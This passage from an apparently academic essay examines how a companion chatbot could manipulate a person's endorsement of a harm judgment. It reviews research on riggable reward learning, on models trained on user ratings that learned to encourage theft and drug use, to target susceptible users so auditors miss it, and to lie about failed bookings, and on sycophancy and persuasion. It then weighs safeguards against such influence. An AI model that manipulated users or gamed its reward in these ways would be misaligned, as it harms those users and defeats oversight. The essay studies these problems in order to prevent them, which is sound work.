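Requiring unanimity is a problem for the endorsement check because it gives every self a veto. While elated, the man with bipolar disorder would veto any interference with his restaurant, so the system couldn't interfere, however strongly he would support it in June. A self that only the system could create also gets a veto, and adding a self to the list can never make a forbidden policy acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that such caution makes alignment trivial unless developers also have a way to evaluate changes in preference.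 Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule may often permit only inaction, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a formula alone, however clever, could be enough. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while she is tired. Once she is energised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even for times when she'll be tired again. Her scores are exactly the same as Bob's, and so is the way each action changes her.

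Many people would approve of nudging Diana and be appalled by what happens to Bob. Any rule based only on the scores and transitions has to treat the two alike, so if both intuitions are right, it will be wrong about at least one of them. The widow could be in either position. A chatbot might turn her confident no into a confident yes by helping her realise that she has been hiding from her friends, or by wearing her down until she calls her grief a sickness.

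A defender of formulas can reply that the model leaves out too much, and that the two cases would no longer look identical if it recorded whether the system had told the truth or whether the person could have walked away. Carroll and colleagues agree that this might work in principle, but they think it would be very hard to capture everything that matters in a set of scores. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) comes to a similar view about people whose moral preferences shift over time. An AI should follow only the legitimate changes, and a developer has to understand what caused a change to know whether it is legitimate.

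If an optimiser could shape how a person judges, that would seriously complicate the endorsement check, which uses only her answer and the conditions in which she gives it. To rule out shaping, the check would also need a history of how she came to judge as she does.

### Which answer raises the score

So far the system has gained from a yes, but under another objective it could gain more from a no. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that can shut its eyes if it is rewarded for not seeing any mess, or make more messes if it is rewarded for cleaning them up.

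A chatbot that scores points for preventing harm has an incentive like that of a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes, which has a reason to make them. The endorsement check counts something as a harm only if the person would endorse that judgment, so every extra yes gives the chatbot another harm to prevent. The easiest way to relieve a lot of loneliness might be to persuade people that their ordinary quiet evenings are lonely and then cheer them up.

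A chatbot that loses points while a harm is present has the opposite incentive. Suppose it loses one point for every week in which the widow would agree that her withdrawal is harming her. Helping her return to the choir takes six weeks and loses six points, while convincing her that she has always been a solitary person takes one week and loses one point. If only the harms that people report count, the chatbot can avoid losing any points by never raising the subject.

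This second incentive produces false noes and is easy to mistake for respect, because a system that accepts the widow's "I'm fine" looks restrained even if it spent a month encouraging her to say so. Commercial interests can also favour either answer. A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to prefer a yes about danger, but one whose income depends on how much people use the product has a reason to prefer a no about attachment to it.

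Rewarding the system for predicting the widow's answer correctly doesn't remove the problem, because the system can raise its score by making her more predictable, whichever answer she gives.

### Finding out the answer or choosing it

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows how each self would judge. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that has to learn what its goal should be while it acts. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. The child earns a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because success in medicine is harder.

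If the parents agree and the child doesn't yet know what they think, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't alter. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning *uninfluenceable*. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Learning is *riggable* when the learner's actions can shift what it expects to learn.

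Learning can be *unriggable* but still influenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child expects a 50% chance of "banker" from either one and can't push the result in a chosen direction. But the choice of parent still decides the career whenever the parents disagree.

For the endorsement check, a widow with a settled view is like the parents who agree, because any fair procedure will find the same answer. The young man is like the parents who disagree if the system knows that a year with the priest leads to one answer and a year with his friends to the other. The search through 20 procedures is riggable even if the system can't predict a single answer, because trying procedures until one gives a yes raises the expected chance of a yes from 30% to 99.9%. If only the first answer counts and the system can't tell which procedures favour a yes, the chance stays at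 30% and the process is unriggable. It becomes riggable again once the system can predict answers well enough to choose between procedures.

Armstrong and colleagues tested several versions in a small grid world, where a software agent can walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. Each step reduces its score by 0.1. The version they treat as correct follows whatever the mother would say. In one test, the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The riggable agent walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict, then went back for the money. It scored 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money.

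In another test, both parents were certain to say "doctor". As long as the riggable agent asked nobody, its objective stayed split evenly between the two careers, so it avoided both parents and took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct standard. A chatbot could do much the same with the widow. If it expects her to say no, and can act on a general estimate for bereaved people when it has no answer from her, it gains by not asking.

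An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its colour. Normally it earns a reward if its side wins, but before the toss it can choose to be rewarded if its side loses instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the switch doesn't count as rigging. But it will always switch, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

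Their remedy is to make the objective depend on what would have happened without the agent. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the reward itself, but tampering achieves nothing if its objective is instead the reward that would have been written had nobody switched it on. Applied to the widow, this rule would use the answer she would have given if she had never talked to the chatbot. Nobody can observe that answer, so the system would have to estimate it, and the estimate could have all the errors of any other prediction. The rule would also discard anything true she had learned from the chatbot.

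Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This applies to an endorsement check that lets the widow correct the system whenever she likes. Fixing her answer in advance would give the system less opportunity to influence it, but would also prevent her from changing her mind.

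## Evidence that AI systems change what people endorse

Experiments can test whether persuasion is as reliable and long-lasting as it is in the ten-week example, and whether training gives a model any tendency to manipulate its users. So far, researchers have mostly studied these questions separately.

### Models trained on users' approval

Developers get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, so they have an incentive to train chatbots directly on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models simulated the users and their ratings.

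In a therapy setting, the user badly wants to do something destructive, such as steal or take drugs, and rewards the chatbot for encouraging him. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging theft and drug use. In another setting, the user is undecided about something like trying a cigarette. If he tries it, he enjoys it and rates the chatbot's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. It raised its score by changing what users did and how they felt afterwards. The formal model of Bob and his conspiracy theories describes the same incentive. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting with the undecided user is unrealistic.

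In another version of the therapy setting, most users were sensible. Even when only 2% would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them. Everyone else still got good advice, which makes the behaviour hard to catch. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user (0.98¹⁰⁰). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language couldn't distinguish this model from the original. In an endorsement check, the susceptible 2% might be people who tend to believe whatever a chatbot tells them about themselves.

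The remedies only partly worked. Safety examples barely reduced harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, though they improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more, but in a setting where the chatbot books travel, the model trained with this filter stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips.

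Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before replying, and it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Developers therefore can't treat a system's stated concern for a user as evidence that it isn't manipulating that user.

No real users took part in these experiments, and the model didn't learn the kind of patient strategy that the ten-week example describes. Training over as many as ten steps produced no more harm than training over one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

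Real products have since had milder versions of this problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said that a new training signal based on user ratings may have contributed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar problem at a team training chatbots for a live product. Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so a model that predicts thumbs up learns to favour flattery. Users also tend to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the concrete answers that follow, so the model undervalues questions. This is a particular problem for an endorsement check, which has to ask them. The team did not train directly on these predictions and used them only as an extra score for ranking possible replies.

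### Flattery and certainty

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it agrees with its users or flatters them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

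Cheng and colleagues paid 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. They instructed the model to treat some participants' conduct as reasonable and justified, and the others' as unreasonable and unjustified. Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to the agreeing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, a difference of 25%. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

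Participants rated the agreeing model's replies 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. This fits the favourable ratings that Sharma and colleagues found in real conversations. Participants called the agreeing and disapproving models objective or fair about equally often.

The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* adds an experiment in which 801 people read a reply they were told came from either an AI or another person. They trusted the reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it shifted their judgment about as much as when they thought a person had. Telling the widow that a machine wrote the comments on her evenings might make her trust the machine less without making her any harder to influence.

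These participants were judging their own behaviour, which is closer to an endorsement check than giving a political opinion would be. But Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so the one-point gap could be because flattery made people surer of themselves, criticism made them less sure, or both.

A longer trial did include an impartial AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), some of the 1,364 American participants discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with an AI that agreed with them, stayed impartial or challenged them, while others used no AI. The agreeing AI left people more certain of their views than the challenging one did, but not detectably more certain than the impartial one. It also didn't make them less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people,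 those who had one conversation with an agreeing AI didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to an impartial one.

Some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from people backing down when a model criticises them. However, Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. If so, an impartial AI also encourages people, so it is a poor stand-in for no influence.

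People's feelings about the others in their lives did change over the three weeks. Those with the agreeing AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the impartial one, though they spent no less time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. The drop in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had classed that measure as exploratory.

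Still, it suggests a way for a chatbot to change the widow's answer without discussing the harm judgment. If its patience makes her old friends seem like hard work, she has less reason to think losing them is bad for her. She could then sincerely deny that her withdrawal is a harm, though she would have called it one if she had never used the chatbot.

Agreement can mislead even someone who reasons well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a person who updates her beliefs correctly but receives only evidence that fits her current guess. She grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. In an online experiment where people tried to discover a hidden rule, a popular chatbot's default replies had much the same effect. The same could happen to the widow if she wonders aloud whether her grief is an illness and the chatbot lists the ways it resembles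 one.

### How far deliberate persuasion goes

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI systems instructed to persuade, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text (for about 14 minutes in the first experiment) and rated it again. The AI systems moved people's ratings about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did.

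Untrained members of the public shifted opinion by about 5 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by about 8, even with paid preparation and cash prizes, and by about 10 after they practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

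Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies were about 54 words long and took around 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

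Groups of persuaders that made more checkable claims changed people's minds more. The total number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

This somewhat supports the worry about overwhelming a person with reasons. It also makes one of the reflection conditions easier to abuse. If a developer requires that the widow have the relevant facts in terms she can follow, the system could meet that requirement by giving her 37 claims that are all easy to follow, even though some are false.

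The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting 2,888 people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Some had talked to Claude Opus 4.6, others to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and a control group had chatted about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large.

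Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the first three experiments rate their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

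The assumption in the ten-week example that the widow stays persuaded after a single week is therefore too pessimistic. But a chatbot she talks to every night can repeat itself, and if the system records her answer at the end of a conversation, the effect has to last only a few minutes. The reflection conditions give her days to think, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would survive those days, because nobody measured opinions between the end of the conversation and the fifth month.

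Some persuasion also lasts longer and leaves people better informed. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. A chatbot that changes the widow's answer might likewise have corrected a mistaken belief, such as that her friends had given up on her. An experiment that only counts changed answers would treat this correction as manipulation.

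### When the label changes the judgment

The endorsement check involves telling people that a state they are in may be harming them, which could itself change how they see the state. Algorithmic labels have had this effect in at least one experiment. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) gave 64 people readings from a sensor that measures skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Depending on the group, the system presented the readings as a sign of being "stressed", as a sign of being "alert and engaged", or without any interpretation.

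The system's interpretation significantly affected what people thought they were feeling. Some overrode their own impression because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions, much as people in choice-blindness experiments defend answers they never gave. If a chatbot tells the widow that its analysis of four months of messages indicates unhealthy dependence, she may defer to it in the same way. However, the experiment was small and did not test whether people would have called the feeling harmful.

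The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews made a broader claim in 2023, the *prevalence inflation hypothesis*. Campaigns and lessons about mental health encourage people to notice and report problems. Some of the additional reports are accurate and come from people who previously had no name for what was wrong. But Foulkes and Andrews suggested that other people come to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder, and that this can make their distress worse. A girl who decides that her nerves before a presentation are an anxiety disorder may start avoiding presentations, which makes her more anxious about the next one. As more people report problems, schools and governments put more effort into raising awareness, which leads to still more reports.

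Part of this idea goes back to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who described *looping effects* in the 1990s. People, unlike quarks, learn how experts classify them and may think and act differently as a result. The experts then have to revise the classification to fit the people it has changed. Hacking's main example was multiple personality disorder. When psychiatrists began to diagnose it more often in the 1970s, patients typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists had come to expect large numbers.

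Looping can undermine the endorsement check even when the person's answer is correct. Suppose the chatbot tells the widow that she is emotionally dependent on it. She starts to think of herself as someone who can't cope alone, stops trying to, and by spring is dependent. If she then agrees that this is harming her, she is right, and more information wouldn't change her mind, but the label has made the harm judgment true. Only a comparison with her baseline would reveal the problem.

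Evidence for prevalence inflation is mixed. *Inform and do no harm* provides the most direct support. It reports that mental health awareness led people to falsely diagnose themselves, and that teaching them about the *nocebo effect*, in which expecting to be ill produces symptoms, made this less common. It also acknowledges that awareness is associated with less stigma and more willingness to seek help.

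Trials of school programmes are much larger. *Universal, school-based, interventions to improve emotional outcomes in children and young people* combines 71 studies of 63,041 young people and finds small average improvements of 0.09 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.11 for depression. A difference of 0.11 means the average pupil who took part ended up better off than about 54% of those who didn't. But *Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions* reports that most such studies are low-quality and that some large recent trials found no benefit or slight harm.

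One of the large trials, MYRIAD, randomly assigned 84 schools with 8,376 pupils to mindfulness lessons or their usual teaching. According to *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, pupils already at risk of mental health problems scored slightly worse on depression risk and well-being after the lessons and a year later, though the differences were too small to matter clinically. A programme based on dialectical behavioural therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions, did clearer harm. *Scoping review*, a survey of research on harm from school programmes, cites a study in which it increased symptoms of depression and anxiety and worsened pupils' relationships with their parents.

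There is also evidence against the hypothesis. *Secular trends in mental health problems among young people in Norway* cites experimental research in which training young people to recognise symptoms had no effect on their mental health. It also mentions a British study that compared English regions over a decade and found that changes in reported problems did not track improvements in attitudes to mental illness. They might have done so if people had simply become more willing to report symptoms.

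Few of these trials test the hypothesis directly. Most of the programmes taught coping skills, so any harm could come from the exercises themselves. Symptom questionnaires are also ambiguous, because a pupil's score can rise if she feels worse, notices distress she used to ignore, or gives the same feeling a more serious name. Both Foulkes and Andrews's hypothesis and the endorsement check depend on telling these apart. For the endorsement check, the distinction matters because learning to recognise a real problem helps a widow, but learning to call her mourning a symptom may not.

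### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tested whether a system can manipulate an endorsement check, though each covers part of the process. In Williams and colleagues' study, the model learned on its own to manipulate users, but those users were simulated. Cheng's and Hackenburg's teams studied real people but told the models what to do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) from how well the attempts work (efficacy). Its experiments concern public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

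The outcomes measured in these experiments also differ considerably from the answer that an endorsement check needs. Someone can change her view of a tax policy, or give 20 pence more to charity, without revising anything she cares much about. Fourteen minutes of argument might hardly affect how the widow sees a grief she has lived with for months. But the participants were mostly paid volunteers talking to a stranger, whereas the widow has confided in the chatbot every night and may give its opinion far more weight. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

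A direct test would be practical. Researchers could recruit people who are unsure whether some habit is bad for them and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would consider the question without a chatbot, as a baseline. The second would go through one fair procedure fixed in advance. The third would use a system free to choose whichever permitted procedure it predicted would lead them to answer yes. A week later, an interviewer who didn't know each person's group would ask for their considered view.

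If 30% said yes after the fixed procedure and 40% after the chosen one, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold, far fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. Ethics would limit the study more than sample size, because the researchers would be trying to convince some people that they were being harmed. They would probably have to start with a low-stakes habit, such as looking at a phone in bed, and the results might not apply to grief.

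## Safeguards against influence on the answer

Developers can limit a system's influence on people's answers before that experiment is done. Some proposals restrict how far the system may change a person. Others remove its reward for changing them, or let someone other than the system ask the question. Each would block some manipulation, but an optimiser could in principle get around any of them.

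### Five constraints on changing a person

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their model tracks the world and a person's beliefs and preferences, all of which can change at every step. Her preferences have layers, from passing wants through practical goals and lasting commitments to abstract values. The system tries to improve her well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints.

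| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ *D*(*t*) ≤ ε₁ | The conflict *D* between layers of her preferences, added up over time, stays small |
| Reflective endorsement | *R*(τ; θ(*T*)) ≤ ε₂ | At the end, she is not too dissatisfied with the whole course of events τ |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step | Her preferences stay close to a baseline |
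| Epistemic integrity | E[error(*t* + 1)] ≤ error(*t*) | Factual errors behind her preferences are not expected to grow |
| Preserving options | None given | The less certain the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her choices open |

Here θ(*t*) is the state of her preferences at step *t*, *T* is the last step, and a γ below 1 gives later conflict less weight. The influence Δ(*t*) is the distance between her expected preferences with the system and those on the baseline.

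A constraint of inner coherence discourages a system from creating conflict within a person. A widow might want to spend tonight with her husband's letters but also think of herself as a loyal friend. The constraint doesn't specify which of these should change, so the system could reduce the conflict by persuading her that friendship never mattered much to her. The constraint can also discourage good questions, because they may increase the conflict for a while by making her notice it.

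Reflective endorsement depends on the person's final state, which is a serious weakness if it is the only test. In the ten-week example, the widow's persuaded self approved of the persuasion and of all nine interventions, so her final dissatisfaction would be zero. A system passes more easily if it changes her more thoroughly. Her final approval is therefore informative only if something else restricts which final self the system can produce, and in this scheme the influence limits have to do that. They need to be tight enough to keep her close to the person she would have become anyway, because otherwise her approval may show only that the persuasion worked.

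Epistemic integrity rules out lying to her, but the system can still choose which of her mistakes to correct. Suppose she wrongly believes that her friends have given up on her, and also that crying every night will damage her heart. Correcting the first belief would make her withdrawal look like a mistake, while correcting the second would make her evenings look harmless. The system could therefore influence her answer by choosing which belief to correct, and either choice would reduce her factual errors.

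The requirement to preserve options has the same weakness as a confidence threshold, because it constrains the system less as the system becomes more certain, even if that certainty is misplaced.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they don't settle how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction, distance or factual error, how large the tolerances should be, or which baseline to use. In education, they suggest, the right comparison might be a human tutor. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's current course reflects addiction or discrimination. Without intervention, the woman whose family kept her out of school would probably stay contented, so a strict limit on influence relative to that baseline would help preserve the effects of what her family did.

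### A small push that flips a verdict

Even a strict limit on influence can let a system change the result. Suppose the widow's agreement with the harm judgment is measured from 0 to 1, and she ratifies the judgment if her agreement reaches 0.50. Without the chatbot, it would stay at 0.47. If the chatbot may shift her agreement by at most 0.02 per step and 0.05 in total, two steps could raise it to 0.51, and she would ratify the judgment.

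| Step | Her agreement | Shift in this step | Distance from baseline | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Two permitted steps change her answer from no to yes. The total would exceed the budget if she stayed at 0.50 for a third step, but a developer might stop counting once the system has the yes.

This example uses Kanwal and Tran's verbal description of the cap, which limits the shift in a single step. Their formula is stricter, because it limits her distance from the baseline at every step, so it would stop her at 0.49. Under the formula, the system could still flip anyone who starts between 0.48 and 0.50. If people's agreement were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that would be 2% of them, and an optimiser would have an incentive to find them.

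A developer could require a margin above 0.50. In the worked example, these limits allow a displacement of at most 0.035, from a push of 0.015 followed by one of 0.02, so counting only answers of 0.535 or more as a yes would cancel the effect. But everyone whose own view lies between 0.50 and 0.535 would then be wrongly counted as a no. Nobody can measure agreement that finely either, because people often change their survey answers within two weeks for no lasting reason.

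The formula can also miss influence because it compares *expected* preferences. Suppose the chatbot tosses a coin to choose between two approaches, one that raises the widow's agreement by 0.20 and one that lowers it by 0.20. Her expected agreement is still 0.47, so the measured influence is zero, but her chance of ratifying has risen from zero to 50%. A developer could catch this by comparing the full range of probabilities with and without the system, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence.

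### Choosing a baseline

A badly chosen baseline can give a system new incentives to misbehave. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines for software agents that lose points for unnecessary changes to a small grid world.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was at the start. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent that loses points for any irreversible departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt so that the customer can't eat it. A chatbot that had to keep the widow's views as they were in October would similarly have a reason to keep her away from her sister, who might change them.

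The second baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. It collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A chatbot that had helped the widow return to her friends could likewise have an incentive to undo that help. One that had persuaded her to say yes could talk her out of it after recording her answer, which would also remove the evidence of its influence.

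The third compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This removes the incentive to undo things, but it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next comparison, and by the time it breaks, it breaks in the baseline too. Telling the widow that people soon tire of the bereaved might also take weeks to affect her. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by predicting how both cases would unfold and comparing the results. That works in a grid world, but with the widow the agent would have to forecast how one remark will affect her over several months.

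*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) approximates life without the system by using a hypothetical recommender that picks items at random. It treats the preference changes under that recommender as safe and flags policies that cause different ones. The paper acknowledges that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the method also penalises some harmless influence. The method would also be hard to adapt to a companion chatbot, because a chatbot that replied to the widow at random would poorly approximate her evenings without one.

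### Removing the reward for changing someone's values

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove a system's incentive to influence people instead of measuring the influence. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to damage on purpose. Their examples include people's political beliefs. The widow's view of her own grief plausibly qualifies too.

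They represent the problem as a diagram of causes, with arrows leading from the system's action to its reward. The system can have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to the reward. In the endorsement check, such a path could run from a persuasive message to the widow's view, from there to permission to intervene, and then to the reward. A *path-specific objective* cuts the path by calculating the reward as if her view had developed the way it would have under some default action. If *a* is the action, *ā* is the default and *Z* is her view, the system maximises

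*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) instead of *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)).

In one of the paper's tests, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a man is standing on the short path and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if he will stay where he is, so it has nothing to gain from pushing him and takes the long path. If he ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

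In the ten-week example, this objective would score every week by the views the widow would have had anyway, so persuading her would not raise the score and the system would do nothing. Carroll and colleagues group the approach with their natural-shifts objective. A system using it could therefore still push Derek into poetry, because his own values favour that plan.

More generally, the system can still influence her as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need the delicate thing to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but stays shut even when used as a mallet. In their simulation of a content recommender, users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even a recommender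 that chose at random caused some drift.

The widow's view of her grief may not be stable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. In the same way, the replies that comfort her most tonight may also make choir practice seem dull. The system is rewarded directly for comforting her, so it still has an incentive to send those replies after the path through her values is cut.

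The developer also has to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the recommender build users' loyalty by serving them well. With a companion chatbot, loyalty is close to the attachment the system is supposed to judge, and a user who trusts the chatbot more may also be more willing to accept what it tells her about herself.

Calculating the objective is difficult too. The developer can simulate how a trusted policy would have affected the person's views, assume a rule for how such views usually develop, or freeze them as they are. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the quantity the system needs. That quantity involves a widow whose circumstances respond to everything the chatbot does while her views develop as if it had acted differently. Nobody can observe such a person. The developer can calculate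 the quantity in a simulation, but only as accurately as the simulation represents her.

The method also removes the reward for good influence. If telling the widow about her full voicemail helps her only by changing her view, the system gets no reward for telling her. *Resist and Update* (2026) attempts a finer distinction for language models' own answers, which should resist a user's pressure but respond to evidence. The two are hard to separate because a user's disagreement is pressure but may also contain evidence. The paper's method was the only one tested that achieved both aims, but it works by holding part of the model's internal state at what it would have been without the pressure, which can't be done to a person.

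*MONA* (2025) uses a simpler method, training an agent on the immediate result of each action and on approval of that action, while ignoring later rewards. The agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the present state and approval. This would rule out a ten-week plan to get a yes, but a system could still choose tonight's question to get a yes tonight.

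### Earlier answers, delayed answers and repeated answers

A more practical way to freeze someone's views is to write them down before she starts using the system. Armstrong and colleagues note that the agent in their envelope example can't influence its goal if somebody wrote the reward an hour earlier. Similarly, a chatbot can't change an answer that the widow gave before she first used it.

However, recorded views become outdated. The widow opened her account to ask for recipes while her husband was alive, and she had no view then about mourning him. People also change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to disregard this and order her some. Always following the record would hold her to her first instruction, whether she is having a moment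 of weakness or has reconsidered.

An optimiser can also influence the answer by controlling how a record applies, without altering the record itself. Suppose the widow once wrote, "Tell me if I ever lose touch with my friends." The system could interpret "lose touch" broadly, or it could cause her to lose touch with them.

It may be better to record how the widow is willing to be influenced. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that any solution has to consider what people want their own preferences to be. She could allow the chatbot to tell her facts about bereavement but forbid it from trying to change how she feels about her husband. Such an instruction might last longer than a verdict on a grief she hasn't yet experienced. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that Facebook could ask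 people how much time they would want to spend on it next month. But the paper warns that platforms have conflicts of interest over the answers, and that it may be wrong to respect some of these wishes.

A waiting period relies on the tendency of persuasion to fade. Suppose a conversation raises the widow's agreement from 0.47 to 0.55, and the effect halves every week. After one week she is at 0.51 and would still say yes, but after two she is at 0.49 and would not. The weekly halving is only an illustration, and real effects may fade faster or more slowly.

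A system can defeat the waiting period by pushing harder or by continuing to push. With the same weekly halving, a push of 0.04 every week would eventually keep her between 0.51 and 0.55. The wait therefore protects her only if the chatbot stays off the subject, which is difficult when she raises it every night. Stopping the conversations would take away something she relies on. And if her withdrawal is harming her, waiting lets the harm continue for another two weeks.

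Asking more than once helps to separate settled answers from passing ones. In the earlier example, half the people have a settled view, which is yes for 30% of them, and everyone else has a fresh 30% chance of saying yes each time. If one yes is enough, half of those who qualify have a settled view. If three yeses out of three are required, 92% do. The developer has to fix the number of attempts in advance, because someone with no settled view has less than a 3% chance of saying yes the first three times, but about a 31% chance of giving three yeses in a row at some point in 20 attempts.

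These figures depend on the assumption that asking doesn't change the answer. Kanwal and Tran argue that "elicitation is itself an intervention", and they review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. A widow who is unsure and says yes once could therefore be more likely to say yes again. Asking her three times whether her grief is harmful also suggests to her that someone thinks it is.

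### Dividing the work

A developer could assign detection, questioning and intervention to different people or systems. One system would flag the widow's withdrawal, an interviewer would question her using a fixed procedure, and someone else would act on the result. This would stop a system biased toward a yes from trying 20 ways of asking to get one.

Kanwal and Tran's model supports part of this arrangement. It distinguishes the AI's actions from the structure of the interaction, such as how options are framed or input is requested, and makes designers and institutions responsible for that structure. Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar division among people, in which a judge may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

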